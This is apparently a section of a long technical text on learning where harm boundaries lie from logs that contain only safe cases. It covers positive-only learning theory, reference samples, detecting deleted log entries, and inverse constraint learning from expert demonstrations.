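Suppose a delivery cart can stop in time if its speed in meters per second multiplied by its load in kilograms is at most 200. The log contains fast carts with light loads (4 meters per second, 50 kilograms) and slow carts with heavy ones (1 meter per second, 200 kilograms). If the analyst assumes that the safe region is a box, with one limit on speed and another on load, the closure includes a cart moving at 4 meters per second with 200 kilograms. The product is then 800, four times the true limit. More safe data will never correct this error, because only an unsafe example could show that the box is too large. A richer set of candidate regions could include the true one, but richer sets are harder to learn and may not be learnable at all.

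The assumption also fails when x does not determine the outcome. In the earlier example, 8 percent of emails to outsiders cause harm. Log C would still contain the 4,600 that did not, and if it stores only the kind of action, the closure rule would classify all emails as safe. The true risk could be well above the company's limit, and the labels would not show it. Wrong labels are just as damaging, since a single failure recorded as a success can extend an interval or box far into the unsafe region.

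Ben-David and colleagues cite earlier results on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which imply that without an assumption of this kind, no learner is guaranteed to approach the best available rule, even with unlimited data.

### An interval and a circle

A robot gripper drops an object if it squeezes too gently and breaks it if it squeezes too hard, so the safe forces form an interval. Suppose a log contains 99 safe grips ranging from 12 to 31 newtons. The closure rule labels this range safe and flags any force outside it, so its only mistakes are flagging safe forces just below 12 or just above 31. Another safe grip from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 2 in 100 chance that it is the smallest or largest and the rule flags it.

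The analyst can also require a confidence of 1 − δ. The rule flags more than a share ε of safe grips only if the log has no grip in the lowest ε/2 of safe forces or none in the highest ε/2. With n safe grips in the log, the chance of this is at most 2(1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is below δ once n reaches about (2/ε) × ln(2/δ). For ε = 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, 738 safe grips are enough. The calculation does not depend on how often unsafe grips occur or at what forces.

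Half-planes are also simple but behave very differently. Suppose a classifier uses two features, scaled so that every case lies on a circle. (Software often scales numerical representations of text similarly, to a length of one.) A straight line can separate any single point on a circle from all the others, so "every point except this one" is always a possible safe region.

Take 100,001 points on the circle, of which one is unsafe. Half of all cases occur at that point, and the other half are spread evenly over the 100,000 safe points. A log of 1,000 safe cases covers at most 1 percent of the safe points, and if the unsafe point was chosen at random, it is equally likely to be any of the points missing from the log. The learner has these options:

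- If it clears all the missing points, it clears the unsafe one, and its error is 50 percent.
- If it flags all of them, it flags at least 99 percent of the safe points, and its error is at least 49.5 percent.
- If it clears some and flags others, its average error lies between these two figures.

No learner can average below 49.5 percent, so every learner does at least that badly for some position of the unsafe point. A longer log doesn't help, because the same argument works whenever there are 100 times as many points as logged cases. The closure rule takes the second option, because a polygon with its corners on a circle touches the circle only at those corners.

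The log would still be uninformative if unsafe cases were less common, but the error would be smaller. The example also depends on the data lying on the circle. If safe cases were spread evenly over a disc, a polygon around a large log would cover nearly all of them. But the theory requires a guarantee that holds for every D, and there is no such guarantee for half-planes.

The same problem arises on a line when the safe region consists of just two intervals. A motor, for example, may be safe at every speed except a narrow band where it vibrates, so its safe speeds form two intervals. The gap between them could be anywhere the log has no data. Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* that unions of two or more intervals are unlearnable without further information about the data.

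### Which regions safe cases can reveal

A 1989 theorem, now a textbook exercise, explains why intervals can be learned from safe cases alone and half-planes cannot. Let H∩ be the set of all finite intersections of candidate regions in H. If the learner may answer with any region at all, H is learnable from safe cases alone exactly when H∩ has finite VC dimension. Intersecting intervals gives another interval, so the VC dimension stays at 2. Intersecting half-planes gives polygons with any number of sides, so the VC dimension is infinite.

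The *one-centered star number* s, which *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) credits to the learning theorist Steve Hanneke, helps explain why. s is the largest number of points such that, for each point, some candidate leaves out that point and contains all the others. It is 2 for intervals, 2k for boxes with k features, and unlimited for half-planes. Intersecting these candidates can produce every subset of the points, so H∩ has infinite VC dimension exactly when s is unlimited. In that case the argument about the circle applies, and no learner succeeds.

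If s is finite, the closure rule succeeds. Take n + 1 safe cases and set one aside at random. The rule flags it only if some candidate contains the other n cases and leaves this one out. By the definition of s, at most s of the n + 1 cases have this property. On average, then, the rule flags at most

s / (n + 1)

of all safe cases. For boxes with eight features and the 899,550 safe actions in log C, this is about 16 in 900,000. If the safe region really were a box, the log would reveal it almost perfectly without a single incident.

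Mansouri and Ben-David found the same dividing line in their work on PU learning. They define the *claw number* as the largest h such that, for every m ≥ h, there is a set of m points where, for any h of them, some candidate leaves out those h and keeps the rest. The claw number is at least 1 exactly when H∩ has infinite VC dimension. They prove that a learner then also needs unlabeled cases, and that the number needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

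### When the answer must be a candidate

A company may need the learned rule in a particular form. For instance, its gate may accept one linear rule but not an intersection of many. A learner that always outputs a member of H is called *proper*. Ben-David and colleagues use a small example to show that requiring a proper learner changes what is learnable from safe cases alone, although it doesn't when both labels are available.

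Suppose a company knows that reading files is safe and that exactly one of two other actions, copying files and emailing them, is also safe. The candidates are {read, copy} and {read, email}. Half of all cases are the unsafe action and the rest are reads, so the log of safe examples contains only reads. The closure, {read}, makes no mistakes on these cases, but it is not a candidate. A proper learner must choose a candidate, so it has to label either copying or emailing as safe. The log is the same whichever of the two is unsafe, so in at least one of the two situations the learner has at least an even chance of being wrong about half of all cases.

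A larger collection of candidates can be easier to learn. Suppose the candidates are {read}, {copy}, and every region that contains reading, copying and sending data to exactly one address from an unlimited list. The log contains many reads and copies and nothing else. The closure, {read, copy}, is again not a candidate, but the learner can now make it one by adding an address picked at random from 1,000 on the list. Any particular unsafe address has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked, so on average the learner wrongly clears at most 0.1 percent of cases.

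The condition behind these examples, *uniform exterior separability*, requires that for every η there is a number M such that, for any log, the learner can list M consistent candidates (repeats are allowed) with no case outside the closure belonging to more than a fraction η of them. Picking from the list at random then clears any given unsafe case with probability at most η. In the example of copying and emailing, the condition fails for η below 1/2, because there are only two candidates and one of the two actions is always in at least half the list. In the example with addresses, a list of 1/η different addresses is enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a proper learner exists exactly when H has this property and a finite VC dimension.

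Their result disproves B. K. Natarajan's 1987 conjecture that proper learning is possible only where a proper learner can avoid false positives altogether. Avoiding them may still be worth insisting on for a safety gate. Even with an average error of 0.1 percent, the gate would always clear whichever address the learner happens to pick. The closure itself is the safer choice if the gate can use it.

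The random choice also matters in theory. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, describe a collection with VC dimension 2 that a proper learner can learn with random choices. The standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether one can learn it without them. This doesn't affect logs in practice, because the example needs an uncountable set of possible cases. For countable sets, which include anything a computer can store, a learner without random choices exists if H also contains the closure of every single case.

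### Adding a reference sample

The learner fails on the circle because it can't tell unsafe points from safe ones that are missing from the log by chance. An unlabeled sample of all cases would solve this, because about half of it would be at a single point that never appears in the safe log.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, prove that the unlabeled sample need not come from the true distribution. It can come from a *reference distribution* that satisfies a smoothness condition. For every set of cases A,

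Pr(A in reality) ≤ (1/σ) × Pr(A in the reference)^(1/q),

where σ is a known number between 0 and 1, and q is a known number of at least 1. In words, whatever happens with noticeable frequency in reality must also appear with noticeable frequency in the reference. The reference may contain any amount of other material, at the price of a smaller σ. If half of it comes from the true distribution and half is irrelevant, the condition holds with σ = 0.5 and q = 1.

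Under this condition, every collection with a finite VC dimension d becomes learnable, including half-planes and unions of a fixed number of intervals. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs about

(d + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

cases from the safe log and as many from the reference. With ε at 1 percent, σ at 0.5 and q at 1, that is roughly 40,000 cases for each unit of d. With q at 2, it is 1.6 billion.

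Rare harm makes the requirement much harder to meet. To be sure of missing at most a tenth of the harm in the running example, the learner again needs an ε of 0.005 percent. Even with σ at 0.9 and q at 1, the formula gives about 500 million cases per unit of d. Lee and colleagues prove a much better bound, about d/(εσ²), if the reference also contains nothing that is much rarer in reality. For nine-dimensional rules, this bound gives about 220,000 cases, which log C could supply.

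### Why ordinary error minimization fails

The obvious way to use a reference sample is to treat its cases as unsafe and train a classifier to separate them from the safe log. This works if the reference matches reality and the two samples have suitable weights. It can fail if the reference is imperfect, as can any other method that outputs a single candidate. Lee and colleagues show this with two uniform distributions, which could describe temperatures at two sites.

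Suppose a machine fails either when it is too cold or when it is too hot, and the company doesn't know which. At a cold site, rescaled temperatures are uniformly distributed from −2 to 1, and the machine fails below −1. At a hot site, they are uniformly distributed from −1 to 2, and the machine fails above 1. The safe log has the same distribution at both sites, uniform from −1 to 1. The reference is a simulator that produces temperatures uniformly from −2 to 2, which satisfies the smoothness condition with σ = 0.75 and q = 1.

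The candidates are half-lines such as "at least −1" and "at most 1". These two fit equally well, since each contains the whole log and three quarters of the reference. But at the wrong site, each wrongly clears a third of all cases. The interval from −1 to 1 is correct at both sites, but it isn't a candidate. So even with a reference, the learner must be allowed to answer with an intersection of candidates.

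The algorithm that Lee and colleagues propose builds one:

1. Among the candidates that contain every logged case, choose the one that contains the fewest reference cases.
2. Delete the reference cases that it leaves out, and repeat the first step with those that remain.
3. After (1/(σε))^q rounds, clear only the cases that lie in every chosen region.

In the example, the first round might choose "at least −1" and delete the simulated temperatures below −1. The second round would then choose "at most 1", and the intersection of the two conditions is the correct interval. With only one round, this is the 2002 method that Mansouri and Ben-David analyzed for PU data.

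The proof that the algorithm clears few unsafe cases uses the number of reference cases deleted in each round. This number never increases from one round to the next, because a candidate region that deleted more would have been the better choice in the earlier round. The last of T rounds therefore deletes at most 1/T of the reference sample. The true safe region contains every logged case, so the algorithm could have chosen it in the last round, and doing so would have deleted no more cases than the actual choice did. So few of the remaining reference cases are unsafe, and by the smoothness condition, few of the real cases that the rule clears are unsafe either.

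The bound covers the amount of data but not the computation needed to find the answer. For half-spaces and normally distributed data, the faster algorithm in the same paper fits polynomials whose degree grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, according to the best bounds the paper lists. At the accuracy that rare harm requires, this takes far too much computation to be practical.

### What could serve as a reference

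For log C, the best reference would be a record of every proposed action, written before the gate decides. Since 900,000 of the 1,000,000 proposals run, anything that makes up 1 percent of executed actions makes up at least 0.9 percent of proposals, so the condition holds with σ = 0.9 and q = 1.

The guarantee would then cover only executed actions. If the gate always blocks some kind of action, that kind appears in the reference but never in the safe log, so the learner will tend to flag it whether or not it is dangerous. So a company can't use this method to find out where its gate is too strict.

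The record must also be separate from the log. If someone deleted the 450 incidents from both, the reference would consist of the 899,550 safe actions and the 100,000 blocked ones. Any kind of harm that occurred only among the deleted actions would have probability zero in the reference, so the condition would fail for every σ and q. The learner could clear all 450 harmful actions and still have an error of only 0.05 percent.

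A simulator can produce states that the real system avoids, and it doesn't need realistic frequencies, but states that never occur in practice increase the amount of data required. If they make up 99 percent of the simulated states, σ falls to about 0.01, and the general bound with q = 1 rises by a factor of 10,000. The analyst can check part of the condition by looking for logged safe states that the simulator rarely produces, but can't tell from the log whether the simulator covers the unsafe states. If a company believes that one of its three simulators is adequate but doesn't know which, it can pool them in equal parts. With q = 1, this divides σ by three and multiplies the required data by nine.

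An assumption about the shape of the data can replace a reference sample. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, study samples from a normal distribution, or certain related families, when only the points inside an unknown region are observed. They use these points to find a distribution in the same family that is close enough to the original to serve as the reference for learning the region. Kouridakis and colleagues make weaker assumptions in a regression problem where a record survives only if its outcome falls in an unknown union of intervals, as when an astronomical survey misses stars of certain brightnesses. They construct a reference by assuming that the noise is normal and that extreme feature values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer.

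Such assumptions are least reliable where a safety analyst needs them. An analyst can see from a log that the safe cases follow a bell curve, but if harm lies far out in the tail, the analyst has to rely on that curve beyond the range of the data.

Some logs have no reference. There may be no recorded proposals and no simulator, or the harm may come from attackers who will try something unlike any past proposal or simulated state. The closure rule can still be used if H contains the true region, but for many choices of H it will flag almost everything that isn't already in the log.

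### Detecting a censored log

A reference can also help answer the simpler question of whether someone has removed part of the log. Statisticians call data *truncated* if every case outside some region is missing. *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation* (2024) treats detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the data come from a known distribution, and the alternative is that they come from that distribution truncated to an unknown region of a given type.

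Detecting that cases have been removed can take far less data than learning the region that survives. *Testing Junta Truncation* (2023) compares the two tasks when the known distribution is a standard normal with k features and the surviving region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. An earlier test detects the removal of a share β with a number of cases proportional to k/β². For a fixed β, the number needed by the best known methods for learning the region is about k raised to a power that grows like √k.

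With k = 8 and a filter that removes 10 percent of cases, the formula k/β² gives 800 cases, ignoring constants. For the 0.05 percent missing from log C, it gives 32 million. Lee and colleagues' test works for many more distributions and needs only samples from an approximate reference, but it learns the region first, so it no longer saves data.

A log of 900,000 actions is therefore too short for a blind search of this kind. Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer actions. Suppose the company suspects that someone deleted every action of one kind, which makes up 0.05 percent of the reference. If nobody had removed anything, the chance of finding none in 6,000 logged actions would be 0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If a few thousand more actions also contained none, the absence would be hard to explain as luck.

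In log C, the deletions thin out some kinds of action without removing them entirely, and a simple count can reveal this too. Suppose the company mail server's own tally shows that 5,000 of every 900,000 actions are emails to outsiders. The log should then contain about 4,998 of them, give or take 140 for chance, but it contains 4,600. The shortfall of 398 is clear evidence that someone removed emails. If harm is the only reason for removal and is rare overall, we can also estimate that about 8 percent of these emails were harmful, with a margin of roughly three percentage points. The log should also contain 2,499 database deletions and contains 2,450, a gap well within the range of chance.

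This comparison reveals a risk from a log with no unsafe labels, but it depends entirely on the tally. The result would look the same if the agent had sent 8 percent fewer emails in the log's period than in the tally's. A mail server that stores the messages would remove the doubt, because the company could match them against the log and read the ones missing from it.

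## Which unsafe states careful behavior reveals

Whether an action is safe can depend on what has to follow it. Suppose a car is traveling toward a wall at 20 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 meters per second every second. To stop, it needs

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters.

At 24 meters the car hasn't touched anything, but even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, it will hit the wall at 4 meters per second.

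A *state* describes everything that affects what can happen next, here the car's distance from the wall and its speed v. The *failure set* contains the states in which harm has already happened, which for the car are only collisions. The *inevitable-failure set* contains every state from which no action can prevent harm. It includes the failure set and, for this car, every state where the distance is less than v²/16. This set also depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 50 meters to stop. Control theorists call this set the *backward reachable tube*. They usually define it for the worst case, so it also includes states from which a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, could force a crash.

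The log of a driver who never crashes contains no states from either set, unless the recording stops too early. A log that stops early, like the robot data that Xue and colleagues describe, can end inside the inevitable-failure set and still be labeled "safe".

### What a detour shows

The closure rule flags every state that the safe examples don't show to be safe, including states that are dangerous and states that nobody had a reason to visit. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to distinguish these cases by using knowledge of what the expert wanted. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal. The shorter route crosses a bridge where a lion is waiting, so the expert takes a longer route. An observer who knows the reward but not about the lion can infer that something rules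 out the shorter route.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives a rule for inferring unsafe examples from a log that contains only safe ones. If a demonstration earns the most reward that the constraint allows, then any other trajectory that the expert could have taken and that would have earned more reward must break the constraint. The rule works only if the expert is close to optimal and the analyst knows both the reward and the *dynamics*, meaning how actions change the state.

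Suppose a driver takes a 12-minute road when a bridge would take 10 minutes. If the driver likes the view from the road, the detour isn't a sacrifice, so it isn't evidence about the bridge's safety. If the vehicle can't make the turn onto the bridge, an analyst who doesn't know this will wrongly mark the bridge as unsafe.

The driver may also take a slower route than necessary. If a demonstration's cost c can exceed that of the best safe route by up to a fraction δ, we can only conclude that routes costing less than c/(1 + δ) are unsafe. With δ at 10 percent, the limit is 10.9 minutes, and the bridge route is fast enough that the bridge must be unsafe. With δ at 25 percent, the limit falls to 9.6 minutes, and we can no longer tell whether the bridge is safe. Chou and colleagues also tried a version with a gradual cutoff on human driving in a simulator. They treated trajectories that cost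 less than 90 percent of the demonstration as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability of being unsafe to zero between 90 and 100 percent. The learned constraint had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

The dynamics are often unknown. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares two families of methods. Optimal control methods use demonstrations efficiently, but typically need equations for the dynamics and a known form for the constraint. Reinforcement learning methods need neither, but usually learn by trial and error, which can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a model of the dynamics to the safe demonstrations alone, and use it in two ways.

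The first use relies on the mathematics of constrained choice. If an expert picks x to maximize a reward r(x) subject to c(x) ≤ 0, then in the simplest case

∇r(x) = λ∇c(x), with λ ≥ 0 and λ × c(x) = 0.

If a small change in x would still increase the reward, λ must be positive, so c(x) = 0 and the expert is exactly on the boundary. For example, a driver who is in a hurry but never exceeds 50 kilometers per hour reveals a limit at 50, while a driver with no reason to exceed 30 reveals only that 30 is allowed. The second use is to generate trajectories near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward and train on them as synthetic unsafe examples. In simulated robot tasks, this produced more accurate constraints and safer policies than existing methods for fixed datasets, which also needed data from policies that might break the constraint. But a model fitted to careful behavior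 is least reliable away from that behavior, and the synthetic examples must differ from it at least slightly.

### A policy and a classifier in a loop

For large problems, nobody can list every better-paid trajectory. Anwar and colleagues search for them with a loop:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding whatever a classifier forbids. At the start, the classifier forbids almost nothing.
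2. Compare the policy's states and actions with the expert's, and adjust the classifier to forbid those that the policy chooses and the expert doesn't.
3. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

The policy trains in a simulator that doesn't include the unknown constraint, so it can cross the lion's bridge without harm. Many classifiers would explain the expert's behavior, so Anwar and colleagues add to the training objective a term that favors the one that forbids the least.

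Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, analyze such a loop as a game between the policy and the constraint. They prove that after enough rounds, one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more often than the expert does. The proof holds even for a suboptimal expert, but it covers only the task the expert demonstrated, and the learned constraint may still be wrong in states that task doesn't lead to.

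The classifier often forbids too much. Training usually rewards some randomness in the policy, so the policy has a chance of reaching every state. The classifier can then best separate the policy from the expert by forbidding everything the expert didn't do.

### The wall or the stopping distance

Even a perfect version of the loop does not recover the failure set. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) begins with a lemma about two experts, one who must stay out of the failure set and one who must stay out of the larger inevitable-failure set. The expert who must avoid failure can never enter the larger set, because a failure would follow. Since the larger set contains the failure set, the other expert never enters the failure set either. The two experts therefore have the same policies to choose from, and the same ones are optimal.

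A wall and a rule against being within 25 meters at 20 meters per second would therefore produce identical driving. No amount of safe driving can show which of the two the driver is responding to, so safe demonstrations do not identify the failure set.

The lemma does not determine which set the loop will find. Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, one round finds the inevitable-failure set. The best classifier scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio between how often the policy visits it and how often the expert does. This score is infinite for states the expert never visits. If the expert behaves randomly enough to visit every state outside the inevitable-failure set, the infinite scores mark exactly that set. No real expert visits every state outside the set, but demonstrations of many tasks can cover those states together.

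Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. One version of the car was agile, and the other had less than half as much control over its speed and turning. They trained the loop on about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and compared the results with inevitable-failure sets computed numerically from the known obstacle and dynamics. For the agile car, the computed set was close to the obstacle. For the sluggish car, both the computed set and the learned constraint were larger. The learned and computed sets matched only approximately, which Qadri and colleagues attribute to parts of the state space that the demonstrations barely covered. They suggest that the distinction between failure and inevitable failure had escaped notice because earlier studies mostly used agile systems, for which the two sets nearly coincide.

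For the car that produced the log, the larger set is more useful, since a warning after the collision is useless. But the larger set can be wrong for a different vehicle. Suppose a truck can brake at only 4 meters per second squared, so it needs 50 meters to stop from 20 meters per second. A constraint learned from the truck would keep the car 50 meters from the wall at that speed, although the car needs only 25.

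In the other direction, the outcome depends on how the truck uses the constraint. Qadri and colleagues consider a policy that plans ahead with the truck's own dynamics and avoids the learned set at all future times. This policy is safe, though sometimes more cautious than necessary. In this example it would start braking exactly 50 meters from the wall. A gate that checks only the current state would let the truck continue at full speed until it was 30 meters from the wall, where the car could still have stopped but the truck could not.

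Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The result should be closer to the failure set. With just the car and the truck, it would be the car's set, which still extends 25 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second. Adding demonstrations from a vehicle with much better brakes would shrink it further. They haven't tested the proposal, and learning each constraint separately may be a weakness, since Kim and colleagues got poor results when they combined separately learned constraints by averaging them or taking the highest value.

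### What a demonstration can prove

Chou and colleagues measured how much information alternatives with higher reward add to safe examples. Each cell in a five-by-five grid is either safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. The expert takes the shortest safe path between two cells. The table shows how many unsafe sets remain possible.

| Demonstrations | Using safe paths only | Also using shorter paths that the expert didn't take |
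|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four demonstrations cross 17 cells, so those cells are safe. Each of the other eight could be safe or unsafe, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. The shorter paths reduce these to three. Two cells remain uncertain because no shorter path passes through just one of them. At least one of the two must be unsafe, but no further demonstration of this kind would show which.

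In general, a trajectory with higher reward than the expert's proves only that at least one state along it is unsafe. To prove that a particular state is unsafe, the analyst needs a trajectory whose other states are all known to be safe. The expert's system must therefore be able to step from a safe state into the unsafe one and back out in the next step. Chou and colleagues prove that every provably unsafe state therefore lies within one step of the edge of the unsafe region. For a robot that moves at most 10 centimeters per step, only the outer 10 centimeters of an obstacle can be proved unsafe. The interior matters little to that robot because it can't get there without crossing the outer layer, but a robot with longer steps might jump over that layer.

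Parts of the outer layer can also go undetected. If the expert minimizes distance and drives straight along the side of a long obstacle, no shorter path exists, so the demonstration gives no evidence that the obstacle cells beside the path are unsafe. These methods also cannot prove that an unvisited state is safe, and the best evidence that a state is safe is that someone has passed through it.

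### Adding more tasks

A driver who only commutes north has no reason to use the roads to the south, so we can't tell from the log whether those roads are safe. Demonstrations of other tasks help because they pass through more states, which proves those states safe. They also make different shortcuts attractive, and avoiding an attractive shortcut is evidence that it is unsafe.

Kim and colleagues show that determining the constraint completely requires as many optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must hold back each expert, and no expert's behavior can be a mixture of the others'. A grid of 25 cells with eight moves each would need 200 experts. Kim and colleagues consider this unrealistic and unnecessary, since the learned constraint needs to be accurate only where a policy's tasks take it. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones,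 the number of demonstrated tasks needed for good average safety grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. This guarantee covers only average safety, so it offers little assurance about a rare task that leads to new states.

One test of the idea used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that had different starting points and goals. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so violated the constraint. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A constraint learned from all ten tasks approximately reproduced the real walls, and policies trained with it matched the experts in reward and violations.

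The tasks help only if they share the constraint and the experts have different goals, so a thousand more northbound commutes add almost nothing.

### When the reward is unknown too

Without knowing the reward, the analyst can't tell whether an expert gave up reward to stay safe or simply preferred the safe action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, where the constraint is known and the reward is not. In their example, an expert chooses between two actions with some randomness. A safety rule limits the second action to 75 percent of choices, and the expert chooses it exactly that often.

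Under this model of choice, an expert without the rule would choose the second action 75 percent of the time if it were worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the first. If it were worth 2 more, the expert would choose it 88 percent of the time. With the rule, any advantage of 1.1 or more leads to the same 75 percent, so an observer who knows the rule learns only that the advantage is at least 1.1. An observer who knows neither the rule nor the reward can't tell whether there is a rule, because an expert without one would behave the same way if the advantage were 1.1.

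Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this information is lost whenever a safety constraint restricts the expert's behavior. They also show that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics and safety limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. We therefore can't infer both the reward and the constraint from the same demonstrations without further assumptions.

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by using only the fact that the demonstrations are safe. They consider constraints that limit the expected total of a cost that is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose one driver speeds for 10 minutes a month and tailgates for 2, while another speeds for 2 and tailgates for 10. If both respect the same limits, then so does any policy that averages 6 minutes of each, because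 its expected cost is the average of the two drivers' costs.

By this argument, a policy is safe if its feature averages lie in the *convex hull* of the demonstrated ones, the same region that the closure rule gives for half-planes. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for every policy outside the hull, some constraint forbids that policy but still allows every demonstration to be optimal for some reward.

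The closure rule can fail badly for half-planes when the safe examples are poorly placed, but optimal experts place them well. If the true safe region has flat sides and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, an expert who maximizes the reward generally ends up at a corner. Once the demonstrations include every corner that matters for the tasks, staying within their hull loses no reward on those tasks. But the number of corners can grow roughly as n raised to the power d/2, for n constraints and d features. With 10 constraints and eight features, there could be roughly 10,000 corners.

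This approach allows any policy whose feature averages lie in the hull of the demonstrations, even if its individual actions are new. In Lindner and colleagues' illustration, demonstrations of left and right turns allow the learner to drive straight ahead. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate the restriction when they object that the learner must replay old behavior and so might do very badly on a new task. But the hull of a few similar demonstrations is small, and a learner confined to it may find nothing useful to do.

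### Demonstrations as the labeled class

As in log C, the states in the loop fit PU learning with "safe" as the labeled class. The states on higher-reward trajectories are unlabeled, because some are unsafe but many are not.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, first assumed that labels are selected completely at random (SCAR). If safe states are labeled with probability f (the labeling propensity), a state is more likely safe than not when its chance of being labeled is above 0.5f. The threshold of 0.5 suits their setting, where every state is either always safe or never safe, but it would be far too lax for harm that happens by chance.

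In this setting, SCAR means that the expert and the reward-seeking policy divide their time among the safe states in the same proportions. An expert who detours around an obstacle breaks this assumption, because nearly all the safe states on the detour are labeled and nearly all those just in front of the obstacle are unlabeled. The log also doesn't determine f, and Peng and Billard set it by hand.

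They also noticed a problem they call *constraint forgetting*. Once the policy learns to avoid an unsafe region, it stops producing data there, and the classifier may start to treat the region as safe again. A safety gate retrained only on the latest log can fail the same way. To prevent this, they store the most clearly unsafe states from every round and keep training on them.

In a second paper, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) call SCAR unrealistic for many environments and replace it with a rule based on distance. Their method, PUCL, keeps only trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstration by a margin that allows for an imperfect expert. It marks a state on these trajectories as unsafe if the state is farther than some threshold from the nearest demonstrated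 states, then trains an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations and the marked states.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without touching tall cylinders, and the method learned a constraint from ten demonstrations. The constraint covered 94.2 percent of the unsafe region, but only 47.6 percent of what it forbade was unsafe. A policy trained with it broke the true constraint in 0.47 percent of time steps. In another test, the task was to infer speed limits from 30 demonstrations. The resulting policy broke the limits in 3.5 percent of steps, compared with 28.1 percent for the method of Anwar and colleagues.

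The results depend on the distance threshold, which Peng and Billard describe as the user's belief about how large the unsafe region is. For a robot with 18 state variables, they chose the threshold by assuming that about 80 percent of the unlabeled states were unsafe. This percentage is a guess at the class prior, which incident reports don't determine either. With a threshold of zero, the method would treat nearly every state that the expert didn't visit as unsafe.

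### Avoiding something out of habit

Suppose the bridge is safe, but the driver with the 12-minute route learned it before the bridge opened and never switched. With δ at 10 percent, the rule of Chou and colleagues marks the bridge as unsafe. The loop does too, because the policy crosses the bridge and the driver doesn't. PUCL also marks it as unsafe if it is far enough from the usual road. The method of Lindner and colleagues doesn't mark the bridge as unsafe, but it may not identify it as safe either.

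*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes this effect for a method that compares the expert with a known reference controller. If the expert departs from the reference for reasons other than safety, the method learns to treat the safe states the expert skips as unsafe. The paper calls the result conservative, which is fair if the only downside is a longer drive. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, try to limit that downside by scoring actions on both reward and estimated safety. This can make the driver less cautious overall, but it can't determine whether this particular bridge is dangerous.

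More trips by the same driver don't help distinguish a habit from a real danger, because both produce consistent behavior. Other drivers help only if they formed their habits independently. The driver's choice is more informative when avoiding the bridge takes much longer. If roadworks stretch the usual route to 50 minutes and the driver then crosses the bridge, the log contains a safe crossing. If the driver still avoids the bridge, either it is unsafe or the driver tolerates routes five times as long as necessary. This makes habit a less likely explanation, although a strict company rule would produce the same behavior.

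An AI agent behind a gate gives up every shortcut the gate blocks, so inverse constraint learning will often recover what the gate forbids, whether or not it is harmful. If only 5 percent of the 100,000 blocked actions would have been harmful, 95 percent of the unsafe examples the method infers from them would be wrong.

A controlled trial can show whether the bridge is safe when the log can't. One crossing is enough if the bridge is either always safe or never safe. If it might cause harm on only some crossings, it would take about 300 crossings without harm to rule out a risk of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

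## Choosing a safe policy without knowing the boundary

Suppose a driver has taken the 12-minute road 3,000 times without an accident. If the risk per trip were 0.1 percent or more, the chance of this record would be at most about 5 percent. We can therefore recommend the road with some confidence, although we still know nothing about the bridge. An analyst can vouch for one policy using only data on the situations and actions it leads to, whereas mapping the harm boundary requires data from both sides of it, or an assumption that replaces the missing side.

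But a policy worth learning usually differs from the one that produced the log, so the analyst needs a way to measure how much of the new policy's behavior the log covers.

### How well a log covers a policy

The *occupancy* of a policy is the share of its time that it spends on each pair of state s and action a:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ × Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² × Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …].

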